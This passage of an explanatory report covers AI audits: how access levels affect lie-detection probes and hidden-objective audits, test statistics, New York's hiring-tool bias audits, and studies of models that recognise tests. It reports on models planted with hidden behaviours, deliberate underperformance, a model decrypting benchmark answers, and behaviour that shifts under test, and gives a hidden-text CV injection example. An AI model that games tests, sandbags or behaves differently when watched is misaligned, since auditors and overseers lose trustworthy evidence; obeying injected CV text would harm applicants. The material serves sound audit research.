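
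| Information available to the probe | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The figures are average AUROCs. On average, access to a single internal layer helped more than having 30 times as many transcripts, but the best results needed both. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The benefit of access also depended on the model. From the text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and for Mistral, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

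With full access and all the transcripts, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. In one of the new settings, a model denied knowing something when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave, and the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Using more transcripts often made these results slightly worse, probably because the probe had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor who reports that a detector "found no lies" should therefore say which kinds of lie it has been shown to detect.

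Two of the three tasks used very small models and artificial data, and the third used transcripts from a benchmark, so the exact figures are unlikely to apply to a real audit. A better method might also achieve more with the same access. The comparison is still useful in negotiations, because if a company refuses to open its model for a fairness audit, the auditor could ask for more queries instead and probably lose little. But more queries would be a poor substitute when checking whether the company's answers are genuine.

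### Looking for a problem nobody has described

In those simulations, the probe's target was always known in advance, but an auditor may have to find out whether anything is wrong at all. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outputs alone are not enough for this. At the time, outside auditors of the leading private models mainly sent inputs and read the responses.

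Their main argument is that a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try. The auditor has to guess which ones matter, and can miss a failure that only an unusual phrase triggers, so an audit that finds no failures does not prove that the model is safe. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing what caused the wrong ones. And if a filter blocks harmful responses, the auditor sees only the filtered result and cannot study the model behind it.

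An auditor with access to a model's internal workings can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use this to search for failures systematically. The auditor can also check what information the model represents internally. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who sees only outputs can try many conversations and look for differences, while one who sees the model's activations can test whether they show if the user is conservative or liberal. If they do not, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt its answers in this way.

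An experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) seemed to support them. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, then had four teams look for this hidden objective without telling them what it was. Three teams found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team that could only send queries failed. But only one team had such limited access, and it lacked both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show which of the two made the difference.

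In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, with less encouraging results for white-box methods. They built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. With ordinary chat, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best result, 58.0%, came from a black-box tool in which a second AI wrote many varied texts for the model to continue.

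Tools that used the activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for some of the easier models, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for the models that were hardest to get to reveal their behaviour. The investigator sometimes ignored useful tools, followed false leads, or had the right evidence but failed to see what it meant. In one case, a tool pointed to features connected with programming competitions, but the investigator still did not discover that the model was cheating on programming tests.

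These results may understate what a skilled auditor could do with internal access, because the investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Sheshadri and colleagues write that how they packaged a tool mattered as much as the tool itself, but may matter less as investigators become more capable. The hidden behaviours were planted on purpose, which may make them easier to find than problems that arise by accident. The researchers cite another 2025 experiment, in which outputs were not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability.

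For much smaller models, the ability to run calculations may matter more than access to the weights. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) had an AI auditor look for a planted relationship in networks of up to 38,401 weights, trained on simulated patients. When the auditor could only read the weights, it did well on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable at 3,457. When it could run calculations, it found the relationship in all 39 attempts, and it did as well by querying the network as by inspecting the weights.

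In a second study, *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) used data from a real stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 models. Half of the models predict whether a patient will die within six months, and the other half predict whether the patient will be dead or dependent on other people's help by then. An AI auditor that could only query the models found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures involved the same model, which had the smallest flaw of its type. A short program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

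However, the AI auditor also reported many other problems, and 60% of those the researchers could check failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but too small to count, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. An auditor using such a tool would have to verify each report before including it. The test was also easier than many real audits because the instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and the models returned precise risk scores, which contain more information than a yes or no.

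The newer studies do not refute Casper and colleagues, because white-box access still allows tests that are impossible without it, and no number of queries can rule out every hidden failure. But the studies show that deeper access is of little value to an auditor who lacks the tools or skill to use it, and that many well-chosen queries can sometimes find more. Casper and colleagues' other recommendation, that every audit disclose the auditor's level of access, is easier to follow and applies whichever method turns out to be best.

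### Why companies refuse access, and how they could grant it

Companies resist deeper access mainly to protect trade secrets and people's private data, and to prevent theft of the model, whose weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Charnock and colleagues add that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that details of its safeguards would help anyone trying to get around them. An auditor who works for several developers might also unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a release.

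Some companies have also argued that access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input/output auditing. The simulations largely support this position for a fairness gap, but not for the other two tasks.

Outsiders already examine trade secrets in other industries, often on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Before a merger, companies often put sensitive files in a "clean room" that only a small team may enter. They keep that team out of decisions where the information could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, with auditors working in the developer's offices or on computers the developer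 monitors. Auditors who work on site may still lack full access. According to Goyal and colleagues, the outside investigators of a 2026 security incident at OpenAI worked in its offices but could not query the main model involved.

A confidentiality contract can limit how the auditor uses and stores what it learns, and make the auditor liable for leaks. The company can also issue accounts that expire, or divide the work so that no single auditor sees everything. Casper and colleagues point out that AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers, so a company's own employees may be more likely than an auditor to take its secrets to a competitor. Even with such a contract, privacy law and export controls may prevent a company from showing some material to some people.

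A third possibility is to let the auditor run tests without holding the model or the data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two trials that used software from the nonprofit OpenMined. In the first, researchers studied whether the video platform Dailymotion promoted sexually suggestive videos more than others. They wrote their analysis using made-up data, Dailymotion approved the code and ran it on the real data, and the researchers received only the results. They found that it did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

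In the second trial, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose contents neither side could read. Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied biology questions. The enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code both had approved, and the test took less than two hours. The trial was a rehearsal, since the model was GPT-2, an old and much smaller model that anyone can download, and the questions were also public. Beers and Toner wrote that using the system with the largest models would need significant engineering work. A year later, Brundage and colleagues reported that it had still been tested only on small models that were not in commercial use.

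Enclaves also protect the auditor, whose test questions lose much of their value if the developer can train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that discussions of access have particularly neglected the evaluator's need for privacy. In the enclave trial, Anthropic could not see the questions but could see the code that fed them to the model.

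None of these arrangements forces a company to cooperate. In OpenMined's trials, the system's owner could reject any question, and Beers and Toner suggest that legislation may be needed for important research that companies would prefer to decline. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count it against a company if it withholds access without a good reason. At the least, an auditor should record the refusal so that readers do not assume the auditor looked and found no problems.

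### Auditing a tool built on a rented model

The example firm can query its language model but has no right to inspect the weights, so it cannot show them to an auditor. This matters little for auditing its promise to test every change before release, because the evidence is in records outside the model.

The auditor can also measure how the finished tool ranks men and women by sending it new pairs of CVs. Because this test measures a fairness gap, the auditor should put most of the effort into the number and variety of CVs. The tool scores each CV out of 100, which gives the auditor more information than a decision to shortlist or reject would. The auditor can repeat some of the tests through an employer's account to check that the firm has not prepared a special version for the audit.

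If the scores differ, the auditor can look for the cause in the parts the firm built, such as its instructions to the model and its scoring rules. For example, the auditor can send the same CVs to the rented model with neutral instructions. If the difference disappears, the firm's instructions are the likely cause. If it remains, the problem may be in the model, but the auditor cannot find out how it arose there. The firm could still change its instructions or rent a different model.

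The auditor still cannot establish whether the model's training data was biased, or rule out that some unusual wording in a CV would change the model's behaviour. Supplier reports may cover some of the supplier's controls, but they do not let the auditor inspect the model. The firm could switch to a model whose weights are public, such as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and run it itself. An auditor could then examine the weights, though usually not all the training data, but access to the weights would probably add little to the measurement of a fairness gap.

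The auditor should state these limits next to the conclusion: "We tested version 240 of the tool by submitting pairs of CVs through its normal customer interface. We did not examine the internal workings or training data of the language model, which another company supplies, and we give no opinion on them." These limits do not make the conclusion a qualified one, because the firm's promise does not cover the inside of the model. If the firm had claimed that "our AI model contains no hidden bias", the auditor would need to examine the model. Without access to it, the auditor would probably have to decline to give a conclusion, and the firm would do better to withdraw the claim.

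## What a limited number of tests can prove

An auditor has time for only a limited number of tests, and customers will use the system in far more cases than the auditor tried. When a system passes every test, auditors can use statistics to draw a definite conclusion about those other cases if the tests meet several conditions. Tests of AI systems often don't meet them.

### No failures in n tests

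Suppose the auditor sends the example firm's tool pairs of CVs that are identical except for signs of the applicant's sex. A pair fails if its two scores differ by more than five points. Let p be the share of all such pairs that would fail. A single pair passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent pairs all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a run without failures would take remarkable luck. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

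(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this shortcut in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a series of more than 30 patients.

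| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | just under 1% | about 10,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | about 5,700 |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | about 1,400 |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 29,956 | just under 0.01% | about 100 |

The test counts come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026). It takes at least 299 tests with no failures to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and at least 2,995 to support "below 0.1%". The last column is the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same approximation. Even a 0.1% failure rate means 1,000 failures in a million uses.

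The 95% means that if the tool's true failure rate were 1%, a run of 299 tests would find no failures only about 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular tool fails less than 1% of the time, which would also depend on what the auditor knew beforehand. Small test sets can also miss rare failures. A system that fails once in a thousand uses has a 59% chance of passing all 520 tests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

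An auditor can still support a claim about the failure rate after a test fails, but needs more tests to do so. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with software that controls simulated robots, gives the number of tests needed to claim a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. For a rate below 1% with 95% confidence, one failure raises the number from 299 to 473. The auditor should fix the number of tests in advance, because someone who keeps adding tests until the result looks good will overstate the confidence.

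### Sampling the firm's records

The same reasoning applies to the sample of 25 change records, except that the total is known. Suppose that 12 of the firm's 240 changes skipped the bias test, instead of the four in the earlier example. The probability that the first record the auditor draws was tested is 228/240, the probability that the second was tested, if the first was, is 227/239, and so on. Multiplying all 25 fractions gives 0.26, so about one such audit in four would miss all 12 untested changes.

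After a clean sample of 25, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that no more than 25 of the 240 changes skipped the test. A sample of 52 would reduce the chance of missing all 12 to just under 5%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single skipped test, the auditor would need to check 228 of the 240 records. A sample can therefore disprove the claim that the firm tested "every change", but it can't do much to prove it. In the earlier example, three of the 238 changes the auditor sampled from had no test file. The auditor drew one of them, change 151, but a sample of 25 would miss all three about 72% of the time.

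An auditor who finds an untested change in the sample cannot replace it with another record. Even one exception in a sample of 25 raises the 95% limit on the number of untested changes from 25 to 40. As with change 151, the auditor has to find out the cause and whether other changes share it. If the records allow, the auditor checks every change. Otherwise, the auditor enlarges the random sample. When estimating a rate, the auditor should not add exceptions found through a targeted search to the random sample, because the search covered changes that were more likely to be exceptions.

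### How AI systems break the assumptions

The limits on a failure rate hold only if the tests resemble real use, are independent of each other, are graded correctly, and run on the version that customers have.

Finding no failures on one kind of input sets no upper limit on the failure rate for another kind. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real questions to chatbots and found that the test requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The real questions came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test requests resemble genuine attacks. Similarly, if the example firm's bias test uses only CVs for office jobs, its result doesn't show how the system treats CVs for other jobs.

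The obvious remedy is to test with real inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a new OpenAI model write another. They used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for tests using OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. But OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally cannot get such data, because users' conversations are private. With an older public collection of chats, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

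Tests are often not independent because their designers write a few templates and vary the details. If a model handles one version well, it will probably handle the next one well too. The auditor corrects for this much as for AI reviewers that make the same mistakes, dividing the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests per template and ρ is the correlation between them. If 300 tests come from 12 templates, with 25 tests each and a correlation of 0.1, they count as only about 88 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

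Repeating a prompt doesn't create an independent test, although it can show whether the answer is stable. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared 20 answers that a small Llama model gave to each prompt under different random settings. A single answer disagreed with the majority for about 7.5% of the prompts. Auditors should therefore state whether they are counting prompts or responses. Anthropic reported harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts in its documentation for Claude 2, but it had collected five responses to each prompt. Kaur points out that users receive individual responses, and that readers cannot calculate the failure rate per response from what Anthropic published.

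Grading is easy when a failure is defined as a gap between two scores. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful or deceptive is harder, and evaluators often leave it to another AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute checked its automated cheating monitor against examples that people had identified. It still describes the monitor's counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. If a grader catches only 80% of failures, 299 tests with no detected failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.25% rather than 1%.

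Finally, the system under test may differ from the one customers use. The worst forecast by Williams and colleagues was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high, apparently mainly because the test set-up differed from the live product. Testing through an employer's account reduces this risk for the example firm, though the result will still become outdated as the firm releases new versions.

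### Tests that measure something else

A test can satisfy all four assumptions and still not measure what its name suggests. If the example firm's tool deducts points for career breaks, which women take more often, both CVs in a pair lose the same number of points and the firm's test detects no difference. An impact ratio calculated from real applicants could reveal this effect, though it has its own statistical uncertainty. The firm's test also uses averages, so if the tool favours men for engineering jobs and women for nursing jobs, the differences can cancel out.

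Published benchmarks are also too narrow to prove that a model is safe. Kaur reviewed eight test suites that people cite as evidence that a model is safe to release. One of them, XSTest, includes 250 harmless requests and measures how often a model wrongly refuses them. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so it tests a model's knowledge of safety rather than its behaviour. Even a test of behaviour may be too narrow, since a model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone rephrases it in the past tense or translates it.

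A model may also get the right answer in a way the test's designers did not intend. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Those answers were correct, but they were not evidence of skill at searching. An auditor who sees only the final score cannot tell them from answers found by searching, so it is worth reading a sample of the full transcripts, particularly the successful ones.

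### Rare and deliberate failures

Random tests are a poor way to look for rare disasters. To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, an auditor would need almost 300,000 tests without a failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time.

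Some failures happen only when someone provokes them. An applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV that tells the language model to award full marks. A random sample of last year's CVs might contain no examples, but the trick would become common once it spread online. This risk has no fixed failure rate, because the rate depends on how many people try the trick.

Auditors therefore also use red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail. One repeatable success proves that the failure is possible, but not that it is common. A failed attempt is harder to interpret because its value as evidence depends on how well the testers can distinguish vulnerable systems from acceptable ones. Kaur illustrates this with invented numbers. If a team breaks 90% of vulnerable systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the system is vulnerable by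 a factor of nine. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to get equally strong evidence that a system fails 0.05% of the time rather than 0.1%. If the team breaks 90% of both kinds, a failed attempt provides no evidence about which kind it tested.

An auditor should try the red team on a system with a known weakness before treating the team's failure to find a weakness as evidence. The auditor also has to count 100 messages as one trial if the tester adapted each message to the last reply.

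### Models that recognise a test

The calculations also assume that the system responds to a test as it would to any other input. A language model may not, because a test can contain clues that it is a test. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to recognise a test, but an auditor is mainly concerned with whether the model then behaves differently.

Current models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors. These figures probably overstate how often models notice a test without being asked. In the OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests at least 98.9%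 of the transcripts from each group of standard tests, 5.4% of real conversations, and 5.1% of the conversations that the researchers had built from real ones. The clues to a test were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months. In December, the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its tests of unreleased models indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

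There is less agreement about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, Peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed. Peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which models whose output stated that they were in a test behaved much as they otherwise would.

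An OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), may help explain the conflict. It compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Peralice's added line may have worked partly because it hinted at the purpose.

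An auditor can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a standard margin, because a test may make a model look better or worse than it is. Developers' own figures don't yet make a correction possible either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But the company did not report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

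One outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its results unreliable. Accountants call this kind of refusal a disclaimer. Experts disagree about whether a disclaimer should be the normal response. The 25 interviewed for the AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* were divided on whether staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave provide meaningful evidence.

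The problem is smaller for the example firm, because its model scores CVs one at a time and a single CV may contain nothing to show that it is invented. But 800 CVs in the same format could still look artificial. The auditor can use realistic CVs and send them through an employer's account, a few at a time. With little extra work, the auditor could also repeat some of the tests with an added sentence saying that they check for sex discrimination. If the scores change, the auditor has a reason not to extend the original result to real applicants. Unchanged scores would be mildly reassuring, although the model might have recognised the test both times.

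### What an auditor can sign

An auditor who finds no failures can sign a statement saying so, but the statement applies only to the tests the auditor ran. It means little unless the reader also knows how many tests there were and what they could detect.

An auditor can sign the stronger claim that "the failure rate is below 1% under these conditions" if the report sets out the conditions. For the example firm, the claim might read: "We drew 299 pairs at random from a collection of 20,000 pairs of invented CVs for office, nursing and driving jobs. We submitted them to version 240 of the tool through an employer's account. No pair's scores differed by more than five points. At 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of the pairs in the collection would produce a larger difference." Even if many of the pairs share a template, this does not create an independence problem, because the pairs were drawn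 at random and the claim covers only the collection they came from. Whether the collection resembles an employer's applicants is a separate judgement, and the auditor should explain its basis.

No number of tests would let an auditor sign the statement "The tool is safe," because it doesn't specify a failure, rate or conditions, and it covers inputs nobody has thought of yet. For harms too rare to test at a realistic scale, Kaur recommends stating openly that clean results are inconclusive and naming the other evidence the company relies on.

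People can base decisions on a claim even when it has this many conditions. Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications a year and its applicants resemble the test CVs. A limit of 1% means that signs of an applicant's sex would move the scores of at most about 50 applicants by more than five points. The employer might accept that if a recruiter reads every CV and treats the score as one piece of advice. If it wanted the tool to reject people automatically, it could first require the firm to pay for 2,995 tests, which would reduce the limit to about five applicants. A recruitment agency with 500,000 applications would have good reason to ask for the larger test from the start, because the original result would allow for 5,000 affected people.

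The number of tests required can also depend on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator that initially thinks a system is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1% or 0.5%. The regulator regards releasing a system with the higher rate as 100 times as bad as delaying one with the lower rate. It would need 915 tests without a failure before approving the release. If the two possible rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, it would need 9,204.

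However, buyers should not treat the upper limit as an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that limits chosen out of caution can lead to bad decisions when people use them in later calculations. If one supplier's tool passes all 299 of its tests and another's passes all 2,995, their limits are 1% and 0.1%. There is ten times as much evidence for the second tool, but it is not necessarily better.

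## What New York's audits of hiring tools showed

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. Researchers have since collected the published audits and interviewed auditors, and the state has examined how well the city enforces the law.

### What the city requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the details. The company that sells the tool has no duty under this law, but its customers are likely to ask it to arrange the audit.

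The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation. It applies only if the employer considers only that output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two customers of the example firm could therefore have different duties. An employer that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60 needs an audit, but one that gives the score the same weight as an interview and a work sample does not.

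The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement. The rules exclude anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the vendor or an employer that uses the tool, or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rules do not require a licence or any particular training. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, they also largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

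The auditor should normally use historical data, meaning the tool's results for real applicants. An employer may rely on other employers' data or on test data only in some situations.

| The employer's situation | Data from several employers | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| It has never used the tool | Allowed | Allowed if there is too little historical data |
| It has used the tool, but has too little data for a statistically significant audit | Allowed if it contributes its own data | Allowed |
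| It has enough data of its own | Allowed if it contributes its own data | Not allowed |

The rules do not define a "statistically significant" audit or set a minimum amount of data that an employer must contribute to the pool. If the auditor uses test data, the published summary must explain why and describe where the data came from.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on the employment section of its website. The summary gives the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results for each group, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. The employer must also post the date it began using the tool, and keep all of this information online for six months after it last uses the tool. The employer does not have to send the audit to the city.

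### One impact ratio and its margin of error

The auditor calculates one of two rates for each group, depending on whether the tool selects applicants or only scores them:

selection rate = people in the group whom the tool selects ÷ people in the group who applied

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median for all applicants ÷ people in the group

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the highest rate of any group

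The auditor calculates this ratio for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of sex and racial or ethnic group, for a total of 23 ratios.

Suppose an employer sets the example firm's tool to shortlist everyone who scores at least 70. It shortlists 120 of 400 men, a selection rate of 30%, and 24 of 100 women, a rate of 24%. The impact ratio for women is 24% ÷ 30% = 0.80.

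If the employer wants to know how the tool will treat future applicants, these 500 people are only a sample, and the ratio has a margin of error. The 3/n shortcut works only for a run of tests without failures, so the auditor needs a different formula. The usual one works with the logarithm of the ratio:

standard error = √(1/24 − 1/100 + 1/120 − 1/400) ≈ 0.194

To get a 95% confidence interval, the auditor divides and multiplies 0.80 by e^(1.96 × 0.194), or about 1.46, which gives a range of about 0.55 to 1.17. The same results could come from a tool that selects women at little more than half the rate of men, or from one that slightly favours women.

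US employers usually compare the ratio with 0.80, known as the four-fifths line. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) traces this threshold to federal guidelines on selecting employees, under which agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws, has called the threshold "merely a rule of thumb".

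The example audit cannot show which side of that line the tool falls on. One more woman on the shortlist would have raised the ratio to 0.83, and one fewer would have lowered it to 0.77. A larger sample would help if the true ratio were farther from the line. If the tool selected 30% of men and 27% of women, the auditor would need about 4,550 applicants, a fifth of them women, for the whole interval to lie above 0.80. The city does not require auditors to publish an interval, but readers can calculate one from the numbers of applicants and the rates.

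New York's law does not require a tool to reach a ratio of 0.80 or any other minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply.

The margin of error is much larger for small groups. The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as the summary gives the reason, the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. But this test depends on the group's share of the data rather than the number of people in it. In one of the city's examples, with 2,571 applicants, the only ratio below 0.80 is for 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected seven. If it had selected eight, the ratio would have risen from 0.79 to 0.90. The auditor could leave out this group's ratio because the group is 0.7% of the data. In another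 of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, two groups contain four people each. Their ratios are 1.00 and 0.67, and the whole difference comes from one person. Each group is 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to report both ratios.

### What the ratio leaves untested

An impact ratio does not show whether the tool picks people who will do the job well. A tool that selected applicants at random would score close to 1.00 for every large group. The ratio also does not explain why results differ between groups. If the women who applied had less relevant experience on average, a tool that measured experience accurately could still have a low ratio for women. One of the city's examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". The audit would not test whether the score measures culture fit or whether culture fit matters for the job.

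The required categories are sex, race and ethnicity, so an employer can publish a complete audit without testing whether the tool marks down older applicants or people with disabilities. Auditors may test other categories, but Gerchick and colleagues found that almost none of the published audits did.

The audit may also say little about how a particular employer uses the score. If the example firm's tool only scores applicants and leaves the cut-off to the employer, the auditor reports scoring rates. The same 500 applicants might then produce these figures:

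| | Above the median score | Scoring rate | Score of at least 70 | Share shortlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 men | 204 | 51% | 120 | 30% |
| 100 women | 46 | 46% | 24 | 24% |
| Ratio for women | | 0.90 | | 0.80 |

The employer would publish 0.90, although its own shortlist has a ratio of 0.80. With a higher cut-off, the gap could be wider still.

Combining employers' data can also hide differences. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women at another. The impact ratio for the less-selected sex is 0.60 at each employer, but in the combined data the tool selects 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.00.

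### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as if they were applying for jobs. The students searched in October and November 2023, for up to 30 minutes per employer. After checking what the students found and contacting the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices telling applicants about the use of hiring tools. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

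These numbers do not measure how many employers broke the law. An employer for which the students found no audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is not covered, or may have posted the audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider cannot tell whether a missing audit is lawful. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops, warehouses or restaurants.

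Employers also have a reason not to publish, because a low ratio could help someone sue them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which could be much less than a discrimination case would cost. That figure assumes one violation a day at the top rate of $1,500, but the law does not make clear whether each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation.

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023, though some auditors declined to take part. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. This suggests that published audits are more favourable than audits overall, but the interviews don't establish by how much. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed about who should count as a legitimate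 auditor. Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had commented on the draft rules, so they were not neutral in that dispute.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reports in its summary of the interviews that it could identify only about 20 employers in the city with a published audit. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found audits from 31 organisations, including some vendors. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry report found that over 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap does not measure violations.

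### What the published audits contained

Wright and colleagues examined 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues later analysed 116 audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. The results differ partly because the first study's figure counts ratios and the second's counts audits. A single audit can contain 23 ratios, and one below 0.80 is enough to include it in the 53%. Some low ratios will also occur by chance, because each group is compared with the group that did best and many groups are small. The 53% is therefore not evidence that half the tools discriminate. None of the low ratios in the larger study came from comparisons by sex alone.

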